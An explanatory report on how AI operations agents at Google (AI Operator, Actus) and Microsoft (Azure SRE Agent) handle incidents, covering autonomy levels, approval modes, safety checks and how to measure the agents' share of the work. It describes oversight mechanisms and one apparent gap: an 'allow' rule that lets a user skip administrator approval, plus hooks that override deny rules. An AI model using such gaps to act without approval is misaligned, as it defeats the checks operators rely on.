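# How much of cluster operations, deployment and security administration AI agents already do

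## What running a computing cluster involves and how to measure an agent's share

A computing cluster is a group of networked servers that software manages as one pool. Search engines, cloud services and AI models run on clusters, and the largest have many thousands of machines. The people who run clusters answer alerts, release software, replace failing machines, decide who can access what, and look for intruders. Google calls its specialists in this work site reliability engineers. Their discipline, site reliability engineering (SRE), is keeping live services available, fast and recoverable. Many of them take turns on call, which means answering alerts at any hour.

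Between 2024 and 2026, the large operators began handing parts of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools to do things like read logs or run commands. The agents' share of the work is harder to measure than company announcements suggest. Clusters were already heavily automated before operators added language models, and a claim that an agent "handled" a fault can mean either that it wrote a summary or that it repaired the fault without human help.

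### One faulty release

Suppose a team releases a new version of the service that checks passwords, and a bug in it rejects some valid ones. A release is a realistic cause of such a failure. ACM Queue's *Fail at Scale* describes six months at Facebook in which the only weeks without an incident were Christmas week and the week when employees had to write peer reviews. People had stopped changing things in those weeks. Machines presumably kept failing, but Facebook's software largely repairs such failures without help. *Deployment and infrastructure changes* consist of releasing software and altering the servers, networks and settings it runs on, often with infrastructure-as-code tools, which apply settings from files.

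Monitoring software detects that failed sign-ins have exceeded a threshold and pages the on-call engineer. The team now has an incident, an unplanned fault that needs a response. *Incident response* is all the work from this point until the service is healthy.

The engineer investigates by reading logs, comparing graphs and looking up what changed in the last hour. A wave of failed sign-ins could also mean that somebody is guessing passwords, so a security analyst may be looking at the same data. *Security operations* is the work of sorting such alerts, investigating them and containing attacks. Investigation carries little risk because it changes nothing in production, the live systems that serve users. In Google's 2026 interview *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, the company's head of site reliability engineering (SRE) gives this as the reason for encouraging very broad use of AI in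 investigation, but he wants a person involved when an agent changes production.

The engineer next chooses a mitigation, an action that stops the harm whether or not it repairs the cause. They could roll back to the old version, switch off the new code with a configuration flag, or move traffic to a cluster that still runs the old version. None of these is always safe. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, notes that when dozens of changes have gone in since the last good version, a rollback may also remove bug fixes and security patches. Moving traffic away from a cluster is risky when regional traffic is at its peak, though harmless when traffic is light.

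Suppose the engineer picks the rollback. The engineer needs permission to request it, and on a sensitive service a colleague also has to approve it. *Access provisioning* is granting, reviewing and removing the permissions of people and programs. Once the colleague approves, the release system reinstalls the old version and the cluster software restarts it across the machines, moving work off any server that fails to come back. *Cluster operations* is the work of keeping the machines usable, including adding capacity and sending broken servers for repair.

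Finally, the engineer checks that failed sign-ins have dropped and stay down. Root cause analysis, working out which change caused the problem and how, often continues afterwards. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) describes a simulated incident in much the same order, with an agent assisting at every stage and a human in the loop.

An agent can take over any one of these steps without the others, including a step that people no longer did.

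### What software already did

At Amazon, the rollback in this story might have started before the on-call engineer arrived. AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2020) announced an account of the company's "hands-off" deployments by Clare Liguori, one of its principal engineers. In a 2021 interview quoted in Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, Liguori said that when a deployment causes the problem, the pipeline has usually begun reversing it before the engineer logs in. The pipeline uses no language model. It releases the change to a small group of machines, monitors the alarms, and then widens or reverses the release according to a rule written in advance.

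This is fixed-rule automation, which is common in clusters. Autoscaling adds servers when load crosses a threshold, and restart rules revive programs that crash. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter of Google's book on SRE, describes a longer history. Around 2008, a team wanted to move the advertising database onto Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, which shifts running programs between machines once or twice a week. Each time Borg shifted a primary database, a standby copy had to take over its role. This failover took 30 to 90 minutes by hand, but the team needed it to take no more than 30 seconds. In 2009 the team finished Decider, a program that completed failovers within 30 seconds 95% of the time, and the team's time on routine operational chores fell by 95%. By the time of the book, thousands of Google's machines went into service, failed and went to repair every day with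 no effort from SRE staff.

Facebook built a similar system for broken servers, an auto-remediation service called FBAR, which it later said dates from 2011. By 2020, a program periodically checked each server and raised alerts, and FBAR picked them up and ran the matching repair (Facebook, 2020). In an early post, Facebook said FBAR did the work of about 200 full-time system administrators and was maintained by two engineers.

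Fixed rules also fail by applying a bad assumption everywhere at once. Google's chapter describes a storage cluster that engineers had configured to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, a setup program treated an unused first disk as a sign that the machine was empty, and it wiped the whole cluster. Copies elsewhere saved the data. A person, or perhaps a decent agent, might have questioned why so many machines suddenly appeared empty.

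Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* argues that each mechanism of this sort removes or softens only some of the possible problems. The incidents that reach an on-call engineer are therefore those the rules did not resolve. An agent should get more credit for resolving an unfamiliar fault, which the rules could not do, than for restarting a crashed program, which software has done for well over a decade. Google's own policy includes this distinction. *AI in SRE*, a May 2026 Google Cloud post by Malesevic and Heiser, states that work which conventional software already automates successfully does not need an AI replacement.

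### Zero Touch Prod

Google went beyond automating chores and set out to stop people from changing production directly. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers, says every change must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through a "break-glass" mechanism, which grants emergency access and records its use for review.

The worries behind it were ordinary: an engineer shutting down a service in an idle cluster might mistype the cluster's name, a quick script to delete old data might run on every machine because of a wrong wildcard, or an attacker might steal an engineer's credentials. Czapiński and Wolafka calculated that if each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, a team of 14 has about a 1.4% chance of suffering at least one. With 100 such teams, or 1,400 people, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1400, or about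 75%.

Google describes one of the tools in a case study on "safe proxies". An engineer who wants to stop a running job sends the command to a proxy, because the servers accept direct connections only in emergencies. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to a permitted group. If the command is sensitive, it also waits for approval from someone in a second group. Then it runs the command and returns the result. Elsewhere in the same book, Google says the wider aim is to remove direct human access to production roles, so the project is as much about access provisioning as about outages.

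Google estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of outages. Its engineers classified a sample of post-incident reports and extrapolated to the rest. The talk gives the figure as a share of outages "in scope" for the project, while the case study gives it as a share of all outages that Google evaluated. These could be the same set, but neither source makes that clear.

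Under Zero Touch Prod, software already carried out the changes, but people still decided on them and, for sensitive commands, approved them. So when a company reports that its agent "executed" a rollback, the execution may be the least novel part. Measuring the agent's share requires knowing whether the agent chose the rollback and whether anyone had to approve that choice.

### Google's L0 to L4 scale

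Google has a scale built around roughly those questions. Malesevic and Heiser say the company developed it to understand how autonomous its systems truly are. Papapanagiotou and colleagues lay it out in a table, which in slightly simplified wording looks like this:

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | "Mitigate" | Actuate | Self-direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
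| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Actuating means carrying out the change. Self-directing means working through a complicated incident to the end, checking what each action does and trying another if it fails.

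The table's "Mitigate" heading is misleading. In the paper's text, the same step is approval, and only that reading fits L2, where software carries out the change after a person accepts the plan. Someone reading only the table could conclude that a person still applies the fix at L2. The paper is also inconsistent about L0. Software does the monitoring at L0 in the table, but the text says that all L0 activity is human-driven and that automation reaches monitoring only at L1. The table is surely closer to practice, since no large operator has people watching graphs around the clock in place of automatic alerts.

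Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the step from L2 to L3 critical because, from L3 on, the system changes production without anyone's approval at the time. They restrict L3 to specific, well-defined scenarios.

A level describes a type of action, so one system can have two levels. Google runs AI Operator, its agent for responding to alerts, at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. Levels also don't measure volume, so an agent that makes one unapproved restart a year has reached L3. The table doesn't distinguish language models from fixed rules either. Decider, a fixed-rule program completed by 2009, fits the L3 row because it detected a failed database, selected the failover and carried it out without anyone's approval.

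### Four ways to count

Converting levels into a share of the work requires counting incidents, and there are at least four things to count. The illustration here uses invented numbers for a company with one agent and 1,000 incidents in a month.

| Measure | What counts | Incidents | Share of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touched | The agent ran at all, even if it only attached a summary | 900 | 90% |
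| Investigated | The agent gathered evidence and named a likely cause | 600 | 60% |
| Mitigated with approval | A person accepted the agent's fix, which then stopped the harm | 150 | 15% |
| Resolved alone | The agent ended the incident and no person approved or acted | 50 | 5% |

The 150 and the 50 incidents don't overlap, and both are among the 600, which are among the 900. In the remaining 800 incidents, a person chose the fix and saw it through, and in 400 of those the person had the agent's investigation to read. This company could truthfully announce that AI handles 90% of its incidents or that AI resolves 5% of them. The 60% doesn't show whether the agent was right. If it named the wrong cause in 200 incidents, it still investigated 600.

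Changing the denominator changes the result just as much. If the company lets the agent act only on a pool of 250 low-priority incidents, the 50 it resolved alone are 20% of that pool. *Incident management*, Microsoft's guide to its Azure SRE Agent, gives a similar example, in which a team sends every low-priority incident to the agent and keeps the high-priority ones for people. Now suppose that restart rules and release pipelines clear another 9,000 faults that month before anyone opens an incident. If those are counted too, the agent resolved 50 faults out of 10,000, or 0.5%. And if 30 of its 50 were restarts that a short script could have done, the language model added only 20 resolutions.

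Microsoft's *Track incident value* describes a customer dashboard that separates some of these counts: incidents the agent investigated, incidents it resolved autonomously, incidents where it supplied evidence and a person finished the job, and incidents a person resolved entirely. This is better than most, but an incident in which the agent proposed a rollback, an engineer approved it and the agent carried it out fits neither "autonomously" nor "a person finished the job". Microsoft's *Operations Hub in Azure SRE Agent* describes a dashboard with a headline "agent-supported resolution rate". The breakdown of that rate includes incidents that people mitigated without an agent, so the rate can't be used as the agent's share without the breakdown.

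### Hours saved

Companies often report time saved instead, which is a real benefit but not a share of the work. In the invented company, if each of the 600 investigations saves an engineer 20 minutes, the agent saves 200 hours a month, even if it never repairs anything.

One tool in use at Google gives the on-call engineer a probable cause and steps for checking it. The tool changes nothing in production, so it carries out none of the mitigations, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it cut the mean time to mitigate by 10% in controlled comparisons. They also credit a set of AI-built investigation dashboards with a cut of roughly 44% "for supported incidents", but don't give the share of incidents that are supported.

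*Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report by Davidovič, uses simulations to show that mean time to mitigate is poorly suited to making decisions or spotting trends. A controlled comparison is much better evidence than a before-and-after average, but the white paper doesn't give the number of incidents or a margin of error for the 10%. Time to mitigate also doesn't measure labour, because ending an outage ten minutes sooner might save ten minutes for one engineer or for each of a dozen people on a call.

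Estimates of hours saved also depend on a guess about how long a person would have taken. Facebook's 200 administrators are such a guess, since it's unclear whether the company would have hired them. Incidents are also only part of the job. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends that SRE teams spend at most half their time on operational work, so on a team that keeps to that limit, an agent that resolved every incident without help would do at most half the job.

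When Microsoft announced the general release of Azure SRE Agent, it said more than 1,300 agents were working on its own services. It credited them with mitigating more than 35,000 incidents and saving engineers more than 20,000 hours "every month". It's unclear whether "every month" applies to the incidents or only to the hours. More importantly, the announcement doesn't include the total number of incidents over the same period, so the 35,000 could be most of Microsoft's incidents or a small fraction of them. It also omits the number of fixes that waited for a person's approval.

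## Google: AI Operator and the system that executes its fixes

Google has published much more about how its operations agents work than about what share of operations work they do. The fullest account is the white paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues, which describes three systems. One gathers evidence about an alert, another works out the cause and picks a fix, and a third checks the fix and carries it out.

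### The first two minutes

When an alert fires, a system called AI Alert intercepts it before it reaches the on-call engineer. AI Alert has about two minutes to investigate, since any delay prolongs the outage. Its agents search monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and service dependency maps in parallel for related anomalies, recent releases and similar past incidents, and they sometimes suggest a cause. AI Alert then attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the source data. It is read-only, so a mistake can mislead an engineer but can't break a service.

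The two minutes delay the engineer very little. Carlesso writes that SREs at Google typically have five minutes just to acknowledge a page. In the 2025 Google Prodcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Haria, a software engineer who builds such agents, says people usually need three or four minutes to get to their desks. By then the agent has either found a likely cause or ruled out a list of common ones. Ramón Medrano Llamas, a Google SRE, thinks a good summary saves the first 5 to 10 minutes of an investigation, though the engineer still has to do the troubleshooting.

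Some alerts start from complaints instead of metrics. A Google system called Detectr groups complaints from social media, support tickets and forums into outage reports. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it has been the main route of escalation for many outages and has reduced customer impact by hundreds of hours in total, but they don't give the number of outages or the period.

### How AI Operator picks a fix

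Google designed its AI Operator agent to respond first to production alerts. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how human experts investigated similar incidents. It forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them by reading logs, checking the state of production and inspecting dependent jobs. For complicated cases, it can start sub-agents that look deeper into one part of the problem.

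Engineers prepared much of the material that AI Operator uses, including conventional programs that return a definite signal (such as an anomaly in a graph), written "skills" for mitigating a given problem, and example prompts that steer the investigation. The agent doesn't need all of these for every incident and uses whatever exists. It will probably be less useful to a team that has written nothing down.

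The agent's choice of fix is also narrow. Google's SREs work from a closed set of standard mitigations, and Carlesso gives draining traffic, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity as examples. An agent that picks from a short list and fills in the details is much easier to check than one that writes its own commands.

After a mitigation, AI Operator waits for a predefined period. If the alert clears, it stops; otherwise it investigates again and forms a new plan. Carlesso's simulated outage shows why a second round is useful. The agent recommended a restart, the engineer agreed, and the restart failed. The agent then found that only this job was failing while its neighbours in the same cluster were healthy, which suggested a problem in the service's own software or settings. After the engineer directed it to the source code, it found a faulty configuration change in under two minutes.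 The demonstration used a command-line assistant steered by an engineer, so it isn't evidence that AI Operator can complete the same loop alone.

Google's classification of this loop seems inconsistent. On its L0 to L4 scale, trying another mitigation after the first one fails belongs to L4, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues place AI Operator at L2 and L3. Perhaps the agent only proposes the second fix and a person decides whether to apply it. If the agent also carries out second and third attempts on minor incidents, it already does some L4 work.

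A cleared alert is also weak evidence that the fix worked. Google wants agents to take over routine incidents such as "known transient task failures", and some transient failures end without any action. If an agent restarts a program during one of these, the restart will appear to have worked. Measuring how often restarts help would require leaving some comparable incidents alone.

If AI Operator can't identify the cause, or if the case falls outside its safe limits, it escalates to a person and posts its whole investigation in Google's incident software. Before then, the agent shows its reasoning step by step, and the engineer can comment or redirect it at each step. Google minimizes the text the model processes at each step, because the model may lose track of the context or invent facts in a long incident.

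### What Actus checks

AI Operator sends a request to Actus instead of running the fix itself. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it an unacceptable risk to give an agent direct access to low-level infrastructure tools. The white paper also calls Actus the Actuation Agent and the Mitigation Safety Verification Agent. Despite those names, it is supposed to enforce deterministic limits, which stay the same whichever language model made the request. Actus does for agents roughly what Zero Touch Prod's safe proxies did for engineers.

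Take the faulty password release from the previous section, and suppose AI Operator wants to roll it back. It picks the rollback from a list of tools that Actus makes available. Actus fills in the necessary parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan. Then it runs these checks:

- A dry run predicts what the rollback would change, without changing anything.
- The rollback has to target an open incident, so an agent can't roll back a service that nobody has reported as broken.
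- No conflicting action may be under way, such as an engineer already moving traffic off the same cluster.
- The risk has to be acceptable under current conditions. These include releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day and the service's error budget, which is the amount of failure that its reliability target permits.

If AI Operator requests to act at L3 and Actus detects a raised risk or an unusual state in production, Actus downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. The same fix can therefore need approval at some times and not at others. Carlesso gives the example of a rollback, which is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a configuration change.

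The tools behind Actus have their own limits. Before draining a cluster, the software checks that there is enough capacity and enforces a global rate limit, whether a person or an agent made the request. Google's rule is that no infrastructure tool should be able to take down production by itself. Such a limit might have contained the damage from the setup program that wiped a whole storage cluster.

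Once the action starts, Actus polls the infrastructure to check whether the action succeeded. Engineers can press a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 permission across the whole fleet. Pressing it during a large outage would hand the agents' incidents back to people at their busiest. Malesevic and Heiser anticipate this problem. Their design principles require every agent to have an automated or manual backup, and require continuity plans to cover AI failures.

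Actus mostly checks whether a fix is safe to attempt, not whether it's the right fix. Suppose an expired certificate caused the failed sign-ins, but AI Operator wrongly attributes them to the release. The rollback could still pass every check, because the incident is open, nobody else is acting and the dry run shows no problems. Google would then lose some minutes to a harmless but useless rollback. That is tolerable in a minor incident, which is presumably why Google allows fixes without approval there first. The white paper doesn't include how often Actus blocks or downgrades a request, which would help measure how often the agent requests something risky.

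### Which fixes go ahead without approval

Putting the pieces together gives the following division of work.

| Step | Critical operation (L2) | Minor incident (L3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather the first evidence | AI Alert | AI Alert |
| Find a cause and select a fix | AI Operator | AI Operator |
| Check that the fix is safe | Actus | Actus |
| Approve the fix | An engineer | Nobody, unless Actus downgrades the request |
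| Carry it out | Actus | Actus |
| Check whether the alert clears | AI Operator | AI Operator |
| Take over when the agent is stuck | An engineer | An engineer |

The two columns don't cover every case, because "critical" describes an operation and "minor" describes an incident. It's unclear what happens to a risky operation in a minor incident, or to a simple restart in a major one. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define either term.

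Judging by Google's public statements, its agents seem to have started making fixes without human approval only recently. On Google's Prodcast in 2025, Medrano Llamas said that all the agents he had seen, including Google's, required human verification before they acted. In January 2026, Carlesso described the command-line assistant as a copilot, not an autopilot. Engineers had to confirm every change, though he expected this requirement to relax as confidence in the agents grew. The white paper that describes L3 for minor incidents followed in May. AI Operator is a different tool from the assistant, so Google may have allowed it to act alone before then.

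The L3 claim appears to conflict with the view of Google's head of SRE, Matt Zelesko, that a person should be involved when an agent changes production. In Google's interview, from around the same time, he also described what agents may do there as "fairly limited". Both accounts could be true if L3 covers a small set of routine fixes, too small to mention in a general answer. He may also have been talking about the tools that ordinary SRE teams build for themselves, which would need tighter rules than a central system backed by Actus.

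In the conference talk *Agents in Action*, Google SREs Peetz and Medrano Llamas also suggest that most of this is still to come. They would like to relieve on-call engineers of routine capacity alerts, stuck releases and noisy low-impact tickets. They describe a system Google is developing in which agents handle "a significant chunk" of such work autonomously.

On volume, Papapanagiotou and colleagues report only that AI Operator has run on "thousands of incidents", which may be a small part of Google's total. Haria said on Google's Prodcast that Google "might have 1,000 incidents per day". At that rate, 5,000 incidents would be five days' worth, or 1.4% of a year's. Haria's number was a loose remark, and the white paper doesn't give the period its count covers, so the comparison shows only that "thousands" is not obviously a lot at Google.

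Neither the white paper nor the accompanying post by Malesevic and Heiser gives the share of incidents AI Operator resolved alone or how often it was wrong. Google doesn't appear to have published either figure since.

### Testing agents against what engineers did

Google says an agent has to show a sustained, statistically significant success rate in testing before it can act alone on a given type of incident. Testing requires knowing the right fix, but Haria said on Google's Prodcast that in 99% of cases his team had no idea what the on-call engineer had done to solve the problem. The team first asked colleagues to fill in a spreadsheet, which Medrano Llamas said they weren't keen to do.

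Google now has less tedious ways to collect answers. A program called IRM-Analyzer reconstructs what the responders did, and in what order, from chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, the incident software also suggests which fix they applied, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This is quick, but a tired engineer might accept a suggestion that is only roughly right.

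Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade the resulting answers by quality. Experts have verified the "Gold" answers. "Silver" answers come from programs whose confidence Google has calibrated against the Gold set, and "Bronze" answers come from rough automatic labelling. The grades matter because errors in the answer key distort the agent's score. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a perfect agent scores 90%. Google therefore keeps sending people a varied sample of incidents to check.

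Every night, Google tests its agents on a rolling set of recent real incidents. It uses recent ones partly because agents need logs and dashboard data to investigate, and Google may keep these for only 20 or 30 days, according to Haria. A language model grades the agent's reasoning and use of tools against the Gold record. Google grades the final fix more strictly, without relying on a language model's judgment. An agent gets no credit for answering only "roll back" and must give the exact parameters, such as which program and which version.

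Google scores these fixes by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's proposed fixes that were right, and recall is the share of the known right fixes that the agent found. An agent that proposes a fix only when the evidence is overwhelming will have high precision and low recall. That is a good trade when the agent acts without human approval, because a person can make the fixes it misses.

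Exact matching probably marks some good answers as wrong. If the engineer rolled back the password release and the agent would have switched off the new code with a flag, the agent scores zero, although either fix would have worked. Exact matching could also mark bad answers as right. If an engineer restarts a program just before the fault clears for another reason, the restart goes into the answer key as the fix.

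A more serious limitation is that a recorded incident doesn't change in response to the agent's actions. The test shows whether the agent chose what the engineer chose, but not what a different choice would have done or how the agent would have recovered from it. Production has no equivalent of the sandbox where a coding agent can run its program to see whether it works, and Haria doubted that anyone would want a "rookie agent" to drain a cluster just to test its hypothesis. The nightly tests are therefore decent evidence about the agent's first choice but much weaker evidence about the retry loop.

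The supply of verified answers also limits which types of incident an agent can qualify to handle. To be 95% confident that an agent picks the wrong fix less than 1% of the time for one type of incident, Google would need to see it pick the right fix about 300 times in a row, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. That is feasible for restarts and capacity shortages but not for rare faults. The 1% is an illustration, because Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish neither the success rate they require nor any agent's score.

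They do show one failure, in which AI Operator misdiagnosed the cause and didn't mitigate the incident. A language model acting as a judge then criticised the agent's logic and filed a bug with a plan for improving it. Some of the errors are mundane. Haria's team found that the agent's tools returned times in different time zones. Engineers knew this but the agent lacked that information, so the team converted all the times to Mountain View time.

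### The 10% and the 44%

Google has published effects on time to mitigate only for tools that help an engineer investigate, not for AI Operator.

The 10% cut in mitigation time comes from Incident Hypothesis, which uses AI Alert's findings to suggest a probable cause. Google tested it with an A/B comparison, in which some cases get the tool and comparable ones don't. The tool only gives advice, which would save six minutes if a typical mitigation takes an hour. It's unclear whether the comparison group already had AI Alert's evidence. If it did, the 10% is what Incident Hypothesis added, and the two tools together may save more.

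The 44% cut comes from Investigation Dashboards, which assemble graphs and evidence for a particular incident so that the engineer doesn't have to hunt through fixed dashboards. They run more than a hundred "troubleshooters", automated symptom checks that product teams wrote for their own services. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say what comparison produced the 44% figure. They mention A/B testing in connection with Incident Hypothesis and similar practices, so the figure may come from an A/B test, but it could also be a before-and-after average.

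Some of the 44% saving may come from applying fixes faster rather than from advice, because engineers can launch fixes directly from playbooks in the dashboard. Language models may not account for all of the improvement either. The white paper attributes a 195% increase in findings, or almost three times as many, to machine-learning anomaly detection, which doesn't require a language model. It doesn't report what share of the extra findings were useful.

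The 44% figure also covers only "supported incidents". Product teams presumably write troubleshooters for faults they have seen before, and familiar faults are easier to diagnose. If Google compared supported incidents with unsupported ones, part of the 44% is the difference between easy and hard incidents. If it compared supported incidents with and without the dashboard, the 44% could be accurate for that group but would still overstate the effect on Google as a whole. For example, if supported incidents account for 30% of all the time Google spends reaching mitigation, a 44% cut in that part lowers the total by about 13%. If they account for 23%, the total falls by 10%, the same as the reported effect of Incident Hypothesis.

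### A fourfold rise in development speed

Google's case for letting agents act rests mainly on the volume of software changes. AI coding tools let developers change software faster, and changes cause incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that SRE must let agents carry out fixes, at L2 and above, to keep the cost of operations steady through a projected fourfold increase in development speed. Advice that shortens each incident by a tenth would not offset that increase.

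The fourfold figure is a projection, and the white paper isn't consistent about what it measures. In one place, organisations are targeting a productivity increase of "up to" four times. In another, they aim to quadruple the number of code changes, and elsewhere the volume of code rises four to ten times. Quadrupling the number of changes would quadruple incidents only if each change stayed as risky as before. Google hopes to reduce that risk by having people review designs before any code exists, keeping the agent that writes code separate from the one that tests it, and making staged releases more sensitive to early signs of trouble. But it also expects line-by-line human review to become impractical, which could make each change riskier.

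Faster development would also make rollbacks less useful, because each one would undo more unrelated changes. Google proposes either disabling the faulty code with a flag or having AI write and deploy a corrective patch during the incident. Writing a patch is much harder than choosing from a fixed list of mitigations, and checks designed for restarts and traffic drains wouldn't establish that new code is correct.

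Zelesko expects SREs to be on call much less as agents improve. In Google's interview he says the company pairs SRE teams in distant locations so that someone is always awake to answer alerts, and he is excited about what it could do without that constraint. Haria said on Google's Prodcast that he didn't want agents to resolve outages without people knowing about them, because engineers learn to design better systems by going through outages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, by contrast, call it counterproductive to artificially preserve manual intervention skills that don't scale, and want SREs to spend their time on guardrails and verified test data. But AI Operator still hands over to engineers the incidents it can't solve, and those will often be the ones that demand the most skill.

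## Microsoft: Azure SRE Agent on the company's own services

Microsoft runs its operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, on its own services and also sells it to customers of Azure, its cloud platform. It has published more figures than Google has, and the product's public documentation explains fairly clearly how the agent gets from an alert to a fix. It's harder to find out how Microsoft's own teams have configured the agent, and the configuration determines how much it does without a person.

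### From an alert to a fix

An investigation can start from a monitoring alert, an incident in a ticketing system such as PagerDuty, a schedule, or a question in chat. The agent reads metrics, logs, recent deployments and the state of the team's cloud resources. Teams can also connect their source code and troubleshooting guides, and the agent keeps notes on past incidents. *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025) describes a mode for complicated cases, where the agent lists possible causes and tests each one against the data.

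Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* gives an invented example in which an alert reports high memory use on a production app at 3:47 am. The agent finds that memory has climbed for two hours to 94%, that there have been no recent releases, and that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. It proposes another restart. Once somebody approves, it restarts the app, checks that memory has fallen to 42% and resolves the incident. In the mode shown, someone must be awake to approve the restart, although Microsoft introduces the example by saying that the agent handles everything "while you sleep".

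The agent makes most of its changes through Azure's command-line tool. Microsoft says the agent can run any command there that a person can, including those that restart an app, resize a virtual machine or grant someone a role. Google's AI Operator, by contrast, picks from a short list of fixes.

There are some fixed exceptions. The agent refuses commands that delete or remove things and all commands for Key Vault, where Azure customers store passwords and encryption keys. It also leaves alone any resource with a read-only lock. The ban on deletion may not cover every way of deleting things, because the sample rules in Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* separately forbid deletion through Kubernetes, the software many clusters use to schedule programs. An agent could also cause an outage without deleting anything, for example by restarting a busy database.

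### What decides whether the agent acts

The agent has its own Azure account, which can only read at first. An administrator can then let it change a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, though Microsoft recommends subscription-wide access only for development and testing. If the agent tries a command that its account doesn't permit, an administrator can let it run that command with the administrator's own credentials.

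Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings that determine whether an agent with permission to make a change must still ask for approval. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to accept it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. The two modes correspond roughly to L2 and L3 on Google's scale. Teams choose a mode for each scheduled task and each response plan (the instructions for handling a given group of incidents).

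By default, a new agent starts in Review mode but a new response plan starts in Autonomous mode, so a team that gives the agent write access and accepts the default plan will have an agent that changes production without approval. Yet Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents. It advises teams to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch to Autonomous mode for the patterns they always approve.

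Review mode also covers only changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email or post a message without approval unless the team adds a rule against it.

Those rules are the tool access policies, which allow, ask about or deny individual tools and commands. The first two names can mislead. An "allow" rule makes a command run immediately even in Review mode, while an "ask" rule doesn't ask anyone in Autonomous mode. For a command that restarts an app, the settings combine like this:

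| Agent's account | Run mode | Rule for the command | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can only read | Either | None | The restart fails unless an administrator lends credentials |
| Can write | Review | None | The agent waits for an administrator |
| Can write | Review | Allow | The agent restarts the app |
| Can write | Autonomous | None | The agent restarts the app |
| Can write | Autonomous | Ask | The agent restarts the app |
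| Can write | Either | Deny | The agent can't restart the app |

Administrators can override all the rules in the table with "hooks", which are scripts or language models that evaluate each command in context. A hook can permit a command that a company-wide rule denies, but the system logs every such override.

The approval step also seems to have a gap. Only administrators can press Approve, but any user can add an "allow" rule for their own conversation with the agent. If the documentation is accurate, an engineer who isn't permitted to approve a restart can use such a rule to skip the approval, as long as no company-wide rule denies the command. Microsoft presents this as a way to give an on-call engineer a temporary override.

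Google's Actus sends a fix back to an engineer when current conditions make it risky. An Azure team could build a similar check as a hook, but the team would have to define what counts as risky.

### Approval since July 2025

Microsoft has quickly loosened the approval requirement. In its July 2025 documentation for the preview version, it told users that they had to approve any action the agent took on their behalf. By October 2026, Autonomous mode was the default for new response plans.

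The announcements at Ignite, Microsoft's conference in November 2026, mostly widened what the agent can investigate and where people can talk to it. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page describes connections to Amazon's and Google's clouds, which let the agent follow a fault from an Azure app to an Amazon database. Google Cloud connections start with read access. The agent can also join a Microsoft Teams chat under its own identity and work with other teams' agents. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) also describes a private preview in Slack. In Microsoft's *Introducing Azure SRE Agent in Azure Managed Grafana* (2026), the agent appears beside a monitoring dashboard and acts with the user's approval.

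One of the Ignite features restricts the agent more than the original product does. Developers who use Azure Container Apps, a service for running packaged programs, can now open a debugging session with the agent from the app's page. The agent asks before it reads anything, sees only what the developer has permission to see, and can't make changes.

Customers appear to choose more cautious settings than the defaults. In a guide for one type of web server, a Microsoft employee writes that teams are typically comfortable letting the agent read their data but wary of letting it act, so they start with read-only access. The employee also found that diagnosis depended less on the model than on the evidence available to it. Azure doesn't centrally collect the web server's request logs or crash records by default, so a team has to set up that collection before the agent can use them.

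### An outside user's two incidents

There is little independent evidence. The most specific account is *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026), in which an IT practitioner describes using the agent on two faults at the same customer.

In the earlier one, visitors to a website saw an error page from Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic. The customer's operations team was on holiday, and the people who were available found that every program was running, then spent a long time reading application logs. The agent quickly found that a security certificate had not renewed automatically and had expired, so Cloudflare was refusing to pass traffic to the site. It also proposed steps to fix the problem.

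A couple of months later, users of the customer's virtual desktops began getting black screens and temporary profiles. By then the team had given the agent more documentation and tools. The agent worked out that the file storage had reached its limit, and msandbu gave it permission to apply the fix.

The agent mitigated the desktop fault with approval, but in the certificate case the account credits it only with the diagnosis and the plan. A person started both investigations, so neither shows what the agent would do overnight on its own. A fixed rule could have caught either problem early by warning that a certificate was about to expire or that storage was nearly full. But nobody at the customer seems to have acted on such a warning, and the agent saved tired or inexperienced people from searching through many unrelated parts. The account's title describes it as success stories, so it can't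 show how often the agent gets the cause wrong.

*Hitzefrei for On-Call* (Reimling, 2026), another independent review, likewise describes an agent that acts on its own only "depending on configuration". Microsoft's published customer figures are more impressive but harder to interpret. In the general-release announcement, Microsoft reports that Ecolab's daily performance alerts fell from 30–40 to under 10. The drop could mean that the agent prevented faults, or that its investigations helped Ecolab remove useless alerts.

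### From 35,000 incidents to 1.5 million

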